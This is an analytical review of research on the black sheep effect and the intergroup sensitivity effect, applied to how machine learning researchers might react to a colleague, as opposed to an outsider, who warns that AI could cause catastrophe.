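# The black sheep effect and machine learning researchers who warn of catastrophe

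## What is the black sheep effect, and what would it predict for a researcher who warns about AI?

The black sheep effect is a reported tendency for group members to rate a fellow member who breaks the group's norms more harshly than an outsider who does the same thing. The social psychologists Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens reported it under that name in 1988. Introductory textbooks often present it as a robust finding, but Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues found no sign of it in six experiments, reported in *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment* (2023).

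Some researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind present AI systems, have said publicly that advanced AI could kill very many people or permanently end human control. Suppose one of them and a philosopher publish the same warning, word for word, in the same week, and other machine learning researchers read both. If the black sheep effect holds here, those readers will think worse of their colleague than of the philosopher.

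Readers may instead believe the colleague where they would dismiss the philosopher, because he has built such systems and has no obvious wish to see his own profession shamed. Some experiments suggest that people resist criticism of their group less when it comes from a member, which psychologists call the intergroup sensitivity effect.

### Why people would be harder on their own

The usual explanation starts from social identity theory. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) defined social identity as the part of people's self-image that comes from the groups they see themselves as part of. They assumed that people want to think well of themselves, that belonging to a group reflects well or badly on a person, and that people judge their own group by comparing it with others. People will therefore try to see their own group (the in-group) as better than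 a group they compare it with (the out-group).

Much of their evidence came from "minimal group" experiments. Experimenters sorted people into two groups on a trivial or openly random basis, then asked each person to divide money between anonymous others identified only by code number and group. In the basic version, participants couldn't give money to themselves, but they still favoured their own group. They also tended to accept less money for their group if that widened its lead over the other. Yang, Schulz and colleagues (2024) take it as settled that random assignment is enough to produce this bias, and ask how much its strength varies between cultures.

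A strict reading of this theory does not predict the black sheep effect, since people who favour their own group should judge a bad member leniently. *Protecting the Ingroup* (Coull, Yzerbyt and colleagues, 2001) concedes this and gives the example of two Christians at a conference where everyone else is Muslim. If one behaves foolishly, the other has a reason to describe him as an exception, or as a doubtful sort of Christian, because the foolishness reflects on them both. He would have no such reason if a Muslim behaved foolishly. Harsh judgement here is a symbolic exclusion, which protects the group's image by treating the offender as not a true member.

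If that is right, the people who care most about the group should react most strongly. Coull and colleagues had 63 psychology students read about four psychologists, one of them a therapist who interrupts his patients and mixes up their records, while a tape recited facts about Andorra. Students who identified strongly with psychologists rated the bad therapist lower than the other students did, and a quiz on Andorra indicated that he had taken up more of their attention. The experiment had no badly behaved outsider for comparison, so it supports the motive but doesn't test the effect itself. If the same motive applies in AI, the people who see being a machine learning researcher as a large part of who they are would judge a researcher who warns about AI most harshly.

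Which behaviour counts as bad depends on norms. A descriptive norm is what group members do or believe, while a prescriptive norm (many psychologists say "injunctive") is what they think members ought to do. Levine and Marques (2016), in *Norm violators as threats and opportunities*, define deviance as a breach of prescriptive norms, which groups enforce with rewards and punishments. This definition doesn't depend on who is right, so a deviant may well have the better argument.

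If only one machine learning researcher in twenty had ever warned of catastrophe, a warning would be unusual, but it wouldn't necessarily offend anybody. For a black sheep reaction, colleagues would also have to think that researchers ought not to give such warnings, perhaps because they should keep to claims they can back with experiments. This requirement is explicit in subjective group dynamics, the theory that Marques and others built around the effect. In this theory, people put deviants down to protect the norms that make their group worth belonging to.

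Some evidence suggests that prescriptive norms (what members should do) affect how people judge group members more than descriptive norms (what members usually do). Christensen, Rothgerber and colleagues (2004), in *Social Norms and Identity Relevance*, found that people who identified more with a group felt better about members who kept its norms than about members who broke them. This result was consistent for prescriptive norms but not for descriptive ones. Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter (2026), in *Intragroup Judgements of Norm Violators Under the Threat of COVID-19*, likewise found that only prescriptive norms were associated with harsher judgement of people who broke pandemic rules, and the association was modest. They found no role for social identity, which is a problem for the theory. But they compared rule-breakers with rule-followers within one group, which is a looser test than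 the black sheep effect strictly requires.

### The effect in numbers

Write R for the mean rating that a set of judges gives to a target, with higher numbers for more approval. A full experiment has four targets: a conforming and a deviant member of the in-group, and a conforming and a deviant member of the out-group. "Deviant" means that the target does what the judges' own norm forbids. Whether the outsider's own group minds is beside the point. The strict black sheep effect is then

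R(in-group deviant) < R(out-group deviant).

A weaker version, which psychologists call in-group extremity, compares differences:

[R(in, conforming) − R(in, deviant)] − [R(out, conforming) − R(out, deviant)] > 0.

In words, deviance costs a member more than it costs an outsider. Rearranging the left-hand side shows how the two versions relate. It equals [R(in, conforming) − R(out, conforming)] + [R(out, deviant) − R(in, deviant)]. The term on the left is ordinary favouritism towards well-behaved members, and the term on the right is positive exactly when the strict effect holds. Favouritism alone can therefore make the sum positive. (The strict version guarantees the weaker one only if judges rate conforming members at least as high as conforming outsiders.)

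The table contains two invented sets of ratings and two real ones. The real ones come from *Perceived Entitativity and the Black-Sheep Effect* (Lewis and Sherman, 2010), in which 53 members of American student fraternities and sororities rated essays, some well written and some full of errors. A good essay represents conformity and a bad one represents deviance.

| Ratings | In, conforming | In, deviant | Out, conforming | Out, deviant | Strict effect | Extremity |
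|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, set A | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 | yes | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Invented, set B | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 | no | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Lewis and Sherman, fraternities and sororities | 6.07 | 1.38 | 4.79 | 1.92 | yes | 4.69 − 2.87 = 1.82 |
| Lewis and Sherman, lecture sections | 5.38 | 3.07 | 5.92 | 2.93 | no | 2.31 − 2.99 = −0.68 |

In set B, the judges rate the two deviants alike, and the whole surplus comes from the higher rating of the conforming member. Applied to AI, set B describes a researcher who loses three points by warning, where the philosopher loses two. His colleagues still rate him no lower than the philosopher, so they haven't singled him out for contempt. In set A, they rate him below the outsider.

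Lewis and Sherman explain the difference between their two rows by "entitativity", or how much a collection of people seems like a real unit. A fraternity has a lot of it, but a section of a large psychology lecture has so little that one student's bad essay doesn't embarrass the others. The statistical support is weak (p = 0.056 for the interaction the argument depends on), and writing badly is only mild deviance. Lewis and Sherman also point out that earlier reports of the black sheep effect came from groups such as professional affiliations, while reports of the reverse, in which people judge outsiders more harshly, came from broad categories such as race. If that pattern holds, we should expect the effect in machine learning, since it is a profession.

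The direction of the deviance also matters. *Collective deviance* (Abrams, Travaglino and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment on how many asylum seekers Britain should let stay. Psychology students learned that psychologists wanted no reduction and that immigration workers wanted a 30% reduction. The students then rated individuals, including either a psychologist or an immigration worker who favoured a 15% reduction. They rated the immigration worker higher, though the two held the same view. They rated a psychologist who favoured a 15% increase about as highly as psychologists who agreed with their group.

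A machine learning researcher who warns of catastrophe resembles the psychologist at 15%, at least if his colleagues see the warning as a concession to the field's outside critics. A researcher who oversells the benefits of AI moves away from those critics. The theory predicts that colleagues will judge the one who warns harshly and the one who oversells leniently, even if both are equally far from what most of the field believes.

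### Liking, credibility, belief and sanctions

People often use "reputation" to cover several different reactions colleagues can have to a researcher's warning. They may like him less, find him less credible, raise or lower their own estimate of the danger, or impose sanctions, such as refusing to hire him or ceasing to write papers with him. The black sheep effect mainly concerns liking and general esteem, while the rival prediction mostly concerns credibility and belief, so both could be true of the same person.

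Experiments seldom measure all four outcomes. Bonetto and colleagues asked participants to rate the deviant on warmth, competence, social distance and blame, and in three of their studies also asked what fine they would impose. None of these measures shows whether anyone came to agree with the deviant.

People who judge a deviant member of their own group more harshly do not always punish him more. In an experiment by Rullo, Presaghi and Livi (2015, *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants*), 49 students played a reaction-time game in which the winner of each round sent the loser a blast of noise. The experimenter had asked everyone to keep the noise below level 8, but one simulated opponent ignored the request. Students judged him more negatively if they believed he shared their degree subject than if they believed he studied another (7.7 against 6.8, where higher is worse). Yet those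 who thought he shared their subject sent him no more noise than the others did (5.25 on average against 5.50). But retaliating loudly would also have gone against the experimenter's request, so the students had a reason for restraint that a hiring committee lacks.

People can also pay close attention to someone they dislike. *When black sheep make us think (2013)* reports four experiments in which people processed information about in-group deviants more systematically than information about out-group deviants, and it links this closer processing to harsher judgments. Levine and Marques describe a line of research, begun by Serge Moscovici, on how minorities change a majority's mind. In Moscovici's account, a dissenting minority creates conflict, which makes the majority attend to the minority's arguments. A researcher who warns about AI could therefore lose friends and still shift opinion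 in the field.

### What a black sheep reaction would look like

Outside the laboratory, people don't fill in rating scales, so evidence for the black sheep effect has to come from sources such as their remarks, and many hostile remarks have nothing to do with it. A remark is evidence for the effect only if it derogates the person, meaning that it expresses a lower opinion of their character, competence or motives. A colleague who writes that a researcher's warning rests on an untested assumption about how AI systems will behave is disagreeing, whereas writing that the researcher has lost his judgment or wants publicity is derogation.

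The derogation also has to be worse than what a comparable outsider gets from the same people. This is hard to establish because a famous researcher draws more comment of every kind than an obscure philosopher does. A fair comparison needs an outsider who made much the same claim with similar prominence.

Finally, the complaint has to be based on the researcher's membership in the group, as in "one of us should know better". *Black sheep and expectancy violation* (Biernat, Vescio and Billings, 1999) links the effect to disappointed expectations of this sort. White participants played a team game with a Black or a white partner, and when the partner did badly, they judged a white partner more harshly than a Black one. People tend to explain an outsider's deviance differently. Khosrowtaj and colleagues (2024), who studied how Germans judge German and Muslim wrongdoers, examined two ways of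 protecting the in-group: treating its own deviant as an exception, and blaming an outsider's deviance on his culture. The equivalent in AI would be colleagues who attribute the researcher's warning to his vanity and the philosopher's warning to his being a philosopher.

Membership can also matter for reasons that have little to do with the group's image. Levine and Marques summarise work by Kieran O'Connor and Benoît Monin on "moral rebels", people who take a principled stand in a morally doubtful situation. Those who took no such stand reject the rebel, mainly because they imagine him reproaching them. An engineer who stays at a company after a colleague resigns in protest may resent the colleague for this reason, whatever the public thinks of engineers.

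### Which group is the in-group?

The signs can be interpreted only if one knows which group the judge has in mind, and with AI researchers that is often unclear. The group may be the whole research field, one company's laboratory, or the specialists in AI safety (research on how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm) within either. A safety researcher who says in public that his employer's next system could cause a catastrophe may be doing just what other safety specialists think he should, while breaking a norm of the company and perhaps one of the field. An average of the field's reactions would mix judges who apply different norms to him.

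Abrams and colleagues studied groups within larger groups in six experiments on attitudes to immigration in Britain and taxation in the United States. Participants gave lower ratings to a group that moved away from the norms of its own larger category and towards those of the rival category. But when that group was their own, they rated it as high as the other groups in the category, or higher. By extension, safety specialists whose views differ from those of other machine learning researchers should think no worse of their own circle for it. They could then defend a member who warns about AI, even as colleagues elsewhere think less of him.

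Colleagues can also stop regarding a deviant as a member of their group. Lewis and Sherman cite an experiment by Eidelman, Silvia and Biernat in which the black sheep effect shrank when participants could reclassify a deviant member before rating him. Machine learning researchers can likewise decide that a colleague who talks about catastrophe has become an activist or a philosopher. If they then judge him as mildly as any other outsider, a survey would show no black sheep effect, even though he has lost his place in the group.

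## How strong is the evidence that groups punish their own deviants more?

The first evidence for the black sheep effect came from small experiments in Belgium, and larger experiments over the past decade have given mixed results. Psychologists don't dispute that people think worse of a group member who breaks the group's norms than of one who keeps them. They disagree about whether people also judge that member more harshly than an outsider who does the same thing.

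### The first experiments

Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens (1988) had Belgian students judge a Belgian or a North African who was likeable, neutral or unlikeable. As Coull and colleagues summarise the result, the students rated the likeable Belgian above the likeable North African, and the unlikeable Belgian below the unlikeable North African.

In a follow-up, this difference appeared only on traits that helped to define the in-group. On other traits that were just as desirable or undesirable, the students were no more extreme about their own group than about the other. Their familiarity with the setting, such as a football match, also made no difference, which counts against the explanation that people simply have stronger opinions about whatever they know well. If the effect carries over to AI, colleagues should be especially hard on a researcher for careless claims about AI systems, but not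 for faults unrelated to the field.

Marques and Yzerbyt (1988) ran two experiments using speeches. In the first, law students judged either two good speeches or two bad ones, believing that a law student had given one and a student of French the other. In the second, each participant judged one good and one bad speech, both by speakers from the participant's own group or both by speakers from the other group. In both experiments, participants judged in-group speakers more extremely, even though those in the second could not compare speakers from the two groups.

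Early experiments in this field had few participants. Bonetto and colleagues report that two experiments by Marques and colleagues had 66 and 37 people, split across four groups in each experiment, and that two by Castano and colleagues (2002) had 46 and 28, split across two groups in each.

To see why this matters, write d for the difference between two groups' average ratings, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. With n people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about

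d = 2.8 × √(2/n).

With nine people per group (37 spread over four), this comes to 1.3, which would be enormous for social psychology. Suppose the true difference is only 0.3. An experiment of this size would then reach statistical significance roughly one time in ten, and only when luck pushed the observed difference to about 1.0, more than three times the truth. If journals mostly print significant results, the published record will exaggerate the effect even if every experimenter is honest. (Experiments in which everyone rates both targets can manage with fewer people, so the calculation is too harsh on some of them.)

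### How the theory explains the effect

Subjective group dynamics traces the effect to people's wish to belong to a good group. According to Levine and Marques, whether a group seems good depends both on how it compares with other groups and on whether its prescriptive norms seem valid. A member who openly rejects a norm makes it look less valid than an outsider who does the same, because the norm is supposed to bind members. The other members therefore reassert the norm by expressing a low opinion of the deviant member. By the same reasoning, they should warm to an outsider who supports it.

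If people derogate deviants to reassert a norm, their harshness should depend on their audience. Coull and colleagues describe an experiment by Marques, Abrams, Páez and Martínez-Taboada (1998) in which participants expected to answer for their judgements to either their own group or the other group. They derogated the in-group deviant much more when they had to answer to their own group. Machine learning researchers might likewise be harsher about a colleague who warns of catastrophe at a conference than in a newspaper interview.

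*Explaining Extremity in Evaluation of Group Members* (Bettencourt, Manning and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis of more than 1,100 effect sizes, tested subjective group dynamics against two theories that overlap with it. According to complexity-extremity theory, people have a more detailed picture of their own group, so a single good or bad fact changes their opinion of a member less. The theory therefore predicts more extreme judgements of outsiders, the reverse of the black sheep effect. Expectancy-violation theory predicts extreme judgements of anyone who defies expectations, whatever their group.

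People pay closer attention to in-group deviants, which may also explain part of the effect. In one experiment in *When black sheep make us think*, participants responded more positively to an in-group deviant when the experimenters made it hard to process the information carefully. In another, prompting participants to process the information carefully made them harsher on the out-group deviant but not on the in-group one. Some of the difference in how people judge the two may therefore not come from a wish to protect the group's image.

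### Commitment, threat and norms

The theory predicts that people who identify strongly with the group will react most strongly, and some early evidence was consistent with this. Coull and colleagues report that Branscombe, Wann and colleagues (1993) found that strong identifiers judged in-group targets more extremely, while weak identifiers judged out-group targets more extremely. Castano and colleagues found that strong identifiers also saw the deviant as less typical of the group.

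Several later experiments failed to find this. Rullo and colleagues found that identification had no effect on how students rated a deviant opponent. Bonetto and colleagues measured how strongly participants identified with the United States in two of their experiments. Identification either made no significant difference or had the opposite effect to the one the theory predicts.

The two New Zealand studies by Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter, published in August 2026, tested identification, threat and norms together. Psychology students (258 in the first study and 196 in the second) read about New Zealanders who followed Covid rules and others who broke them, for instance by going to work while sick. On a nine-point scale, they rated the rule-followers 6.70 and the rule-breakers 4.37 in the first study, and 6.94 and 4.36 in the second. Students who identified more with New Zealand showed a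 somewhat larger gap in the first study, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for norms and other attitudes.

Threat made no difference either. In the first study, some students imagined a deadlier variant of the virus and others a milder one. Those who imagined the deadlier variant were more frightened but no harsher on people who broke the rules. In the second, the researchers told some students that nine in ten New Zealanders followed the rules exactly, and others that only two in ten did. This slightly changed what students believed about other people's behaviour, but it did not change how they judged rule-breakers.

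Prescriptive norms accounted for about 8% to 10% of the variation in harshness, and part of this modest link may come from how the norms were measured. One of the statements used to measure them was that it would be okay to criticise someone who ignored the guidelines, and people who agree with that are likely to criticise such a person.

The students rated only New Zealanders, so the studies don't test the strict effect. Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter nevertheless describe the gap between rule-followers and rule-breakers as clear evidence for the black sheep effect. They acknowledge that the lack of an out-group may also explain why identification didn't matter.

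### The deviant's standing

A newcomer may break a norm out of ignorance, an excuse a full member doesn't have. Pinto, Marques, Levine and Abrams examined the role of a member's standing in the group in a 2010 paper subtitled "Who triggers the black sheep effect?", and again in 2016.

Levine and Marques summarise the later experiments, in which participants judged a deviant alongside someone who kept the norm. Their treatment of the deviant depended partly on the other person's status in the group. When both were full members of the in-group, participants rated the deviant very low and the conforming member very high, and they strongly endorsed the norm. When the deviant was a full member but the conforming member was only marginal, participants derogated the deviant least and endorsed his position most.

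This suggests that the reception of a researcher who warns about AI will depend on who argues against him. A prominent researcher whose best-known critics are equally prominent should get a harsher reception than one whose critics are on the edge of the field. This is an extrapolation from experiments on other groups, but it's more specific than predicting that eminence makes a researcher's reception better or worse.

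Groups may treat deviant leaders differently. Abrams, Travaglino and colleagues proposed in 2018 that groups tolerate deviance from leaders who seem to embody the group and to have earned its support, which they called "deviance credit". The rank of the person judging can matter too. Levine and Marques describe work by Stamkou and colleagues in which higher-ranking people preferred norm followers over norm violators more strongly than lower-ranking people did. This held when rank was a lasting trait of the person, but not when it varied with the situation.

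### When people can act on their opinion

In most of these experiments, people read about a stranger and filled in a form. To get closer to real interaction, Rullo and colleagues had students in groups of four, all in one room, play the noise game described earlier.

The students rated a deviant from their own subject about 0.7 standard deviations lower than one from outside it. But with 26 people judging an insider and 23 an outsider, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3. The interaction was also less real than it looked, because a computer played all the opponents.

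Rullo and colleagues also measured blood pressure. Among students who faced a deviant from their own subject, those who retaliated less had higher systolic pressure, but there was no such link among students who faced an outsider. The researchers suggest that students found it a strain to hold back against one of their own. The sample was small and eight people had incomplete readings, so this is at most a hint that restraint can conceal a strong reaction.

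*Exemplary Self-Discipline, Leniency towards Others* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2024) found that people do sometimes act on a grievance against a fellow group member, using a game with real payments. After 148 Chinese students estimated numbers of dots, the researchers told them all that they were "overestimators" and paired each with a computer-simulated partner described as an overestimator or an underestimator. In each round the student could invest up to 100 tokens. The investment tripled, and the partner either returned half or kept everything. The partner shared fairly for four rounds, cheated for two and then apologised.

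After the apology, students raised their investments in an outsider from 44.6 to 57.2 tokens, but their investments in a fellow overestimator only from 46.1 to 48.4. During the cheating, they had cut their investments by similar amounts whichever group the partner belonged to, so the black sheep effect appeared only after the apology.

In a second experiment with 161 students, the difference appeared only when players competed for a bonus. Under competition, investments in outsiders recovered from 31.4 to 50.4 tokens, while investments in insiders fell slightly, from 44.6 to 40.0. When rewards depended on the players' joint total, trust recovered in both groups. Neither result is very secure, because the key comparisons only just reached significance (p = 0.026 and p = 0.048).

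Cao and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yudkin and colleagues (2020) in which 43% of children chose to punish a wrongdoer from their own group, against 17% for one from another group. However, Rullo and colleagues, who had told their students to keep the noise down, found no difference in punishment.

### Six experiments that found no difference

The main challenge comes from six experiments by Bonetto and colleagues, which independent teams ran in France and the United States between 2016 and 2018 with 1,132 participants. Each participant in the main analysis judged either a deviant insider or a deviant outsider. The pooled difference between judgments of insiders and outsiders was d = −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.06), and none of the 17 separate measures showed a significant difference.

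The table lists the six experiments. The last column shows the average of each experiment's published effect sizes, with signs adjusted so that a positive number means people judged the insider more harshly.

| Judges | What the deviant did | Insider and outsider | People | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans online | Started a fight at the 2016 Olympics | American fans, Australian fans | 300 | −0.07 |
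| American students | The same | American fans, Australian fans | 199 | 0.18 |
| American students | The same | American fans, Russian fans | 209 | −0.04 |
| French students | Gave homophobic answers to a questionnaire | A 21-year-old, a 50-year-old | 143 | 0.27 |
| French adults online | Described himself as stubborn and always right | A French person, a Belgian | 120 | 0.18 |
| French students | The same | A 21-year-old student, a 50-year-old employee | 161 | −0.14 |

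The pooled figure seems to contain a mistake. A high score for warmth favours the target, but a high score for blame counts against him. The published results suggest that Bonetto and colleagues combined the two without reversing either, in which case real differences could have cancelled out. Their confidence interval also looks too narrow. A standard error of 0.03 is roughly right for about 3,490 independent people, the number they would get by counting each participant once for every measure. For 1,132 people, it should be nearer 0.06.

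Correcting both problems changes little, and the central finding still holds. The averages in the table, weighted by sample size, give d = 0.04, with an interval from about −0.08 to 0.16. The early experiments could detect only large differences, and this interval rules out anything close to that size.

It is an open question whether these studies tested the theory fairly. They were conceptual replications, which test the same idea with new materials instead of repeating an earlier experiment. The researchers didn't preregister their plans, although they report every study and share their data. The studies also left out conforming targets, so they couldn't test in-group extremity, the weaker version of the effect. For this reason, Bonetto and colleagues say that they did not replicate the black sheep effect as such, but the studies did test its strict version.

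The Olympic experiments have a more serious problem. The article described a fight between American and foreign fans, so when the foreigners started it, their victims were American. This gave American judges a reason unrelated to norms to be harsh on the outsiders, and that harshness would hide a moderate black sheep effect. These three experiments supplied 708 of the 1,132 participants.

The French experiments avoid this, but the groups in them are weak. A 21-year-old student may not think of "people my age" as a group whose reputation he has to protect, and stubbornness does little harm to France's reputation. The experiment with the largest difference concerned homophobia. Readers may have expected better of a young person than of an older one, so disappointed expectations could explain the difference just as well as group loyalty does. The French experiments alone average 0.09, with an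 interval from about −0.10 to 0.28.

Bonetto and colleagues suggest that the effect might require strong identification with the group, or that attitudes to deviance have changed since the 1980s. Both are possible, but suggestions like these can explain away any negative result, and the identification data from their own experiments don't support the first one.

### Harsh on the man, mild on his culture

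*(N)One of us but all of them!* (Khosrowtaj, Teige-Mocigemba and Yzerbyt, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments on how people blame a wrongdoer and his culture. German participants read news reports in which police accused either a German called Andreas or an Afghan called Ahmed of rape.

In the first experiment, 437 participants each read about one man, either a German or an Afghan. They blamed the two equally and judged them equally guilty. Khosrowtaj and colleagues think the report left too much doubt about whether the man had done it, so in the second experiment (283 people) he confessed after police confronted him with the evidence or passers-by caught him in the act. Participants read about both men, one after the other, and blamed the German slightly more, 6.28 against 6.21 on a seven-point scale. In the third experiment, which had 703 participants and made the men's guilt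 slightly less certain, the figures were 6.15 and 5.95.

The order of the reports made a large difference. When participants read about the Afghan first, they blamed the German more. When they read about the German first, they blamed the Afghan more in the second experiment and the two about equally in the third. Khosrowtaj and colleagues conclude that people may need to have an out-group in mind before they judge their own deviant more harshly. The same averages also suggest that participants tended to blame whoever they read about second.

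| Average blame | German, read first | Afghan, read first | German, read second | Afghan, read second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | 6.26 | 6.04 | 6.30 | 6.38 |
| Third experiment | 6.12 | 5.73 | 6.18 | 6.17 |

In both experiments, participants judging their first rapist blamed the German more than the Afghan, by about 0.3 standard deviations in the second experiment and 0.4 in the third. The gap disappears in second judgements, perhaps because people who have just condemned one rapist feel obliged to be at least as hard on the next. If so, the effect doesn't require a prior comparison, which fits the speech experiment in which participants heard from only one group.

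This is the best recent evidence for the strict effect, but something other than group loyalty could explain it. In the second experiment, the researchers introduced the task as an international study of how different cultures see sexual assault. German participants who read this may have gone easy on an Afghan suspect to avoid looking prejudiced, which would produce the same result as a black sheep effect.

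The findings about culture were more consistent. In all three experiments, participants blamed German culture for the German's crime less than they blamed Afghan culture for the Afghan's (2.89 against 3.27, 2.42 against 3.15, and 2.68 against 3.55). The third experiment also tested whether entitativity mattered by telling some participants that Germans were alike and closely connected and others that they weren't. Participants believed what they were told, but it didn't affect whom they blamed.

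### What to assume about machine learning researchers

Most people in these experiments were students, and the rest were mainly volunteers recruited online. They judged fellow nationals, people of their own age or people on the same course. Machine learning researchers differ in ways that could strengthen the effect. They chose their profession, many have built their lives around it, and their colleagues' reputations affect their own funding and standing. They also compete with one another for jobs and credit, and Cao and colleagues' students failed to forgive members of their own group under competition.

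Other differences could weaken the effect. Much of the deviance in the experiments was plainly bad, such as rape, cheating or incompetence. A warning about AI is an opinion, and some who hear it will think it is correct or at least honourable. Researchers also know a good deal about each other's work, so they can judge a colleague on more than the label and paragraph of text used in experiments.

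We can safely assume that researchers who believe their colleagues should not issue such warnings will think worse of those who do. In every study that compared rule-breakers with rule-followers, people judged the rule-breakers more harshly, and the differences were large. No comparable evidence supports the assumption that researchers will think worse of a colleague than of an outsider who says the same thing. A reasonable starting estimate for that difference is between zero and 0.3 standard deviations, with the higher figure more likely where the norm is central to the profession, the breach is beyond doubt and colleagues are watching.

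Even an effect of 0.3 would be hard to see outside a laboratory. If we picked one reader's rating of the colleague and another reader's rating of the philosopher at random, the colleague's would be lower about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A few dozen published remarks are too few to detect a difference of that size. If remarks about well-known researchers turned out to be far more hostile than remarks about comparable outsiders, the average effect in these experiments would be too small to explain the gap.

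## When does a group take criticism better from its own members?

People usually take criticism of their group better from a fellow member than from an outsider. The evidence for this intergroup sensitivity effect is stronger than the evidence for the black sheep effect, which is the tendency to judge a deviant member more harshly than a similar outsider. If the intergroup sensitivity effect applies to machine learning researchers, they will take a warning of catastrophe better from a colleague than from a philosopher who publishes the same words.

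Experiments on criticism often measure both liking and agreement, and they tend to find that people like a critic from their own group more than an outside critic and agree with him more. Because both effects concern liking, they lead to opposite predictions about what colleagues will think of the critic. Which prediction is right may depend on conditions such as who else is listening and how secure the group feels.

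### The same criticism from an Australian and a foreigner

In *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) had Australians read a script in which a speaker either criticised or praised Australia. Some readers believed the speaker was Australian, and others believed the speaker was foreign. They tolerated criticism from an Australian surprisingly well but reacted defensively to criticism from a foreigner. University students reacted in the same way to criticism of university students. In a further experiment, the researchers traced the difference to readers' judgements that criticism from a member was more legitimate and more constructive.

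Readers might simply have trusted the Australian critic more because an Australian presumably knows more about Australia than a foreigner does. *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (Hornsey and Imani, 2004) tested this by varying how much experience the foreigner had of the country. The University of Queensland's press release about the work, *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004), says the speaker called Australians intolerant of Asians, racist towards Aborigines and uncultured. Most readers agreed when the speaker was Australian, and only 5% strongly disagreed, but half strongly disagreed when the speaker was English. Readers also found the English critic less likeable.

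This is a very large difference. If opinions follow a normal curve, raising the share who strongly disagree from 5% to 50% means shifting the average opinion by about 1.6 standard deviations.

Readers were as defensive towards a foreign critic who had lived and worked in Australia for several years as towards one who had never been there. Their view of whether the critic meant to be constructive statistically explained why they took criticism better from Australians, but their view of the critic's experience did not. In the third experiment, Hornsey and Imani found that a lack of experience could hurt an Australian critic, even though having it didn't help a foreign one.

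Machine learning researchers might believe a colleague over a philosopher because of the colleague's expertise or because of his loyalty to the profession. These experiments support only the second reason. They suggest that a philosopher who spent five years learning to train neural networks would gain little credibility, because researchers would still doubt his motives. But judging a nation's manners takes no special training, and technical knowledge may well matter more when the subject is how an AI system will behave.

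Better arguments may not help outside critics either. Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013), in *Shooting the messenger*, compared four models of how argument quality might change the effect, and concluded that people reject outside critics however good their arguments are.

### How large is the insider's advantage?

Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, describe the classic studies as largely underpowered, with too few participants to detect the effect reliably. They also point out that participants only filled in rating scales, without having to give anything up. In their own preregistered experiment, with much greater statistical power, they found the effect in both ratings and behaviour.

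In a conference abstract, Thürmer and McCrea summarise ten behavioural experiments. In five of them, with 656 participants in total, people completed less of a set task after reading criticism from an outsider than after reading the same criticism from a member of their own group, apparently because they spent time arguing back. In the other five, with 787 participants, people paid more to punish the outsider, but they did not pay to punish outsiders who made neutral comments. Two registered reports, which a journal accepts before anyone knows the results, confirmed the effect with 1,459 and 828 participants.

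The most detailed figures come from *They Have a Point* (Ireland, Turner and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered study of American students. Each student read an interview with a 27-year-old man who made three criticisms of the student's own racial group. He might tell white students, for example, that white Americans had a serious problem with drug abuse. His name and photograph showed whether he belonged to the group. Students then rated his comments and his personality from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more approval.

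The table shows the average ratings. The letter g stands for the difference measured in standard deviations, and it is practically the same as d for samples of this size.

| Students | Comments: insider | Comments: outsider | g | Personality: insider | Personality: outsider | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 3.88 | 2.40 | 1.24 | 4.00 | 2.56 | 1.18 |
| Latino American | 3.83 | 2.44 | 1.32 | 3.86 | 2.99 | 0.78 |
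| European American | 4.16 | 3.67 | 0.41 | 4.03 | 3.82 | 0.17 |

The insider did better in every comparison, but by very different amounts. Ireland and colleagues suggest that students may have taken the outsider's comments as racial prejudice, which is a reasonable suspicion when a white man tells Latino Americans that their group is prone to crime. Machine learning researchers have no comparable reason to suspect a philosopher of bigotry, so the figures for European Americans are probably a better guide to how they would react.

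Those figures suggest that the insider's criticism has an advantage of about 0.4 standard deviations over the outsider's. The insider himself is better liked by about 0.2, but the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.4, so this second advantage may not exist. A reasonable estimate for the black sheep effect was between zero and 0.3 in the opposite direction. Neither literature firmly establishes whom colleagues in a group like theirs would like better.

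The researchers analysed only 827 of the study's 1,290 students, having dropped people for reasons such as failing a quiz on the interview or finishing too quickly. If students misread one version of the interview more often than another, dropping them would have made the groups less comparable. But an earlier paper, *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023), reports the same effect among students from all three groups.

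Ireland and colleagues also found that ratings of legitimacy and constructiveness accounted for all of the insider's advantage. This supports Hornsey's explanation less strongly than it seems to, because students who gave high ratings on those questions also tended to call the comments fair and to agree with them. People may describe a critic as constructive because they agree with the criticism. We can't tell from the ratings which judgement came first.

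An outsider can reduce his disadvantage by praising the group before criticising it. When Ireland and colleagues had some outside critics do this with the students' group, European Americans rated the outsider's comments at 4.36 and his personality at 4.59, both higher than their ratings of an insider who offered no praise. Praise also helped with the other two groups, including African Americans, whose rating of the comments rose from 2.40 to 3.24 although the paper's abstract describes them as an exception. Criticising his own group as well did not help the outsider, although Hornsey and others had found in 2008 that it helped critics of another nation. A philosopher who praised the achievements of machine learning before criticising the field might therefore be at little disadvantage for being an outsider.

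### Loyalty or manners?

Hornsey explains the effect by social identity, arguing that an outsider's criticism threatens people's good opinion of their group, and they defend themselves by doubting the critic's motives. The effect could also come from a common convention that people may criticise their own family but should leave other families alone. If so, people with no stake in the matter should show the effect too.

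Ireland and colleagues describe an experiment by Sutton and others (2006) in which British participants read criticism of Australians. The participants preferred the critic and the comments when the critic was Australian, and they saw it as more normal for Australians than for outsiders to criticise Australians.

Thürmer and McCrea found that the effect was even larger among bystanders than among members of the criticised group, in behaviour as well as in ratings. People were also more sensitive to criticism of another group than to criticism of their own, which is hard to explain as self-defence. Thürmer and McCrea had expected convention to affect only what people say, and had predicted that only members who identified strongly with the criticised group would give something up to act against an outsider.

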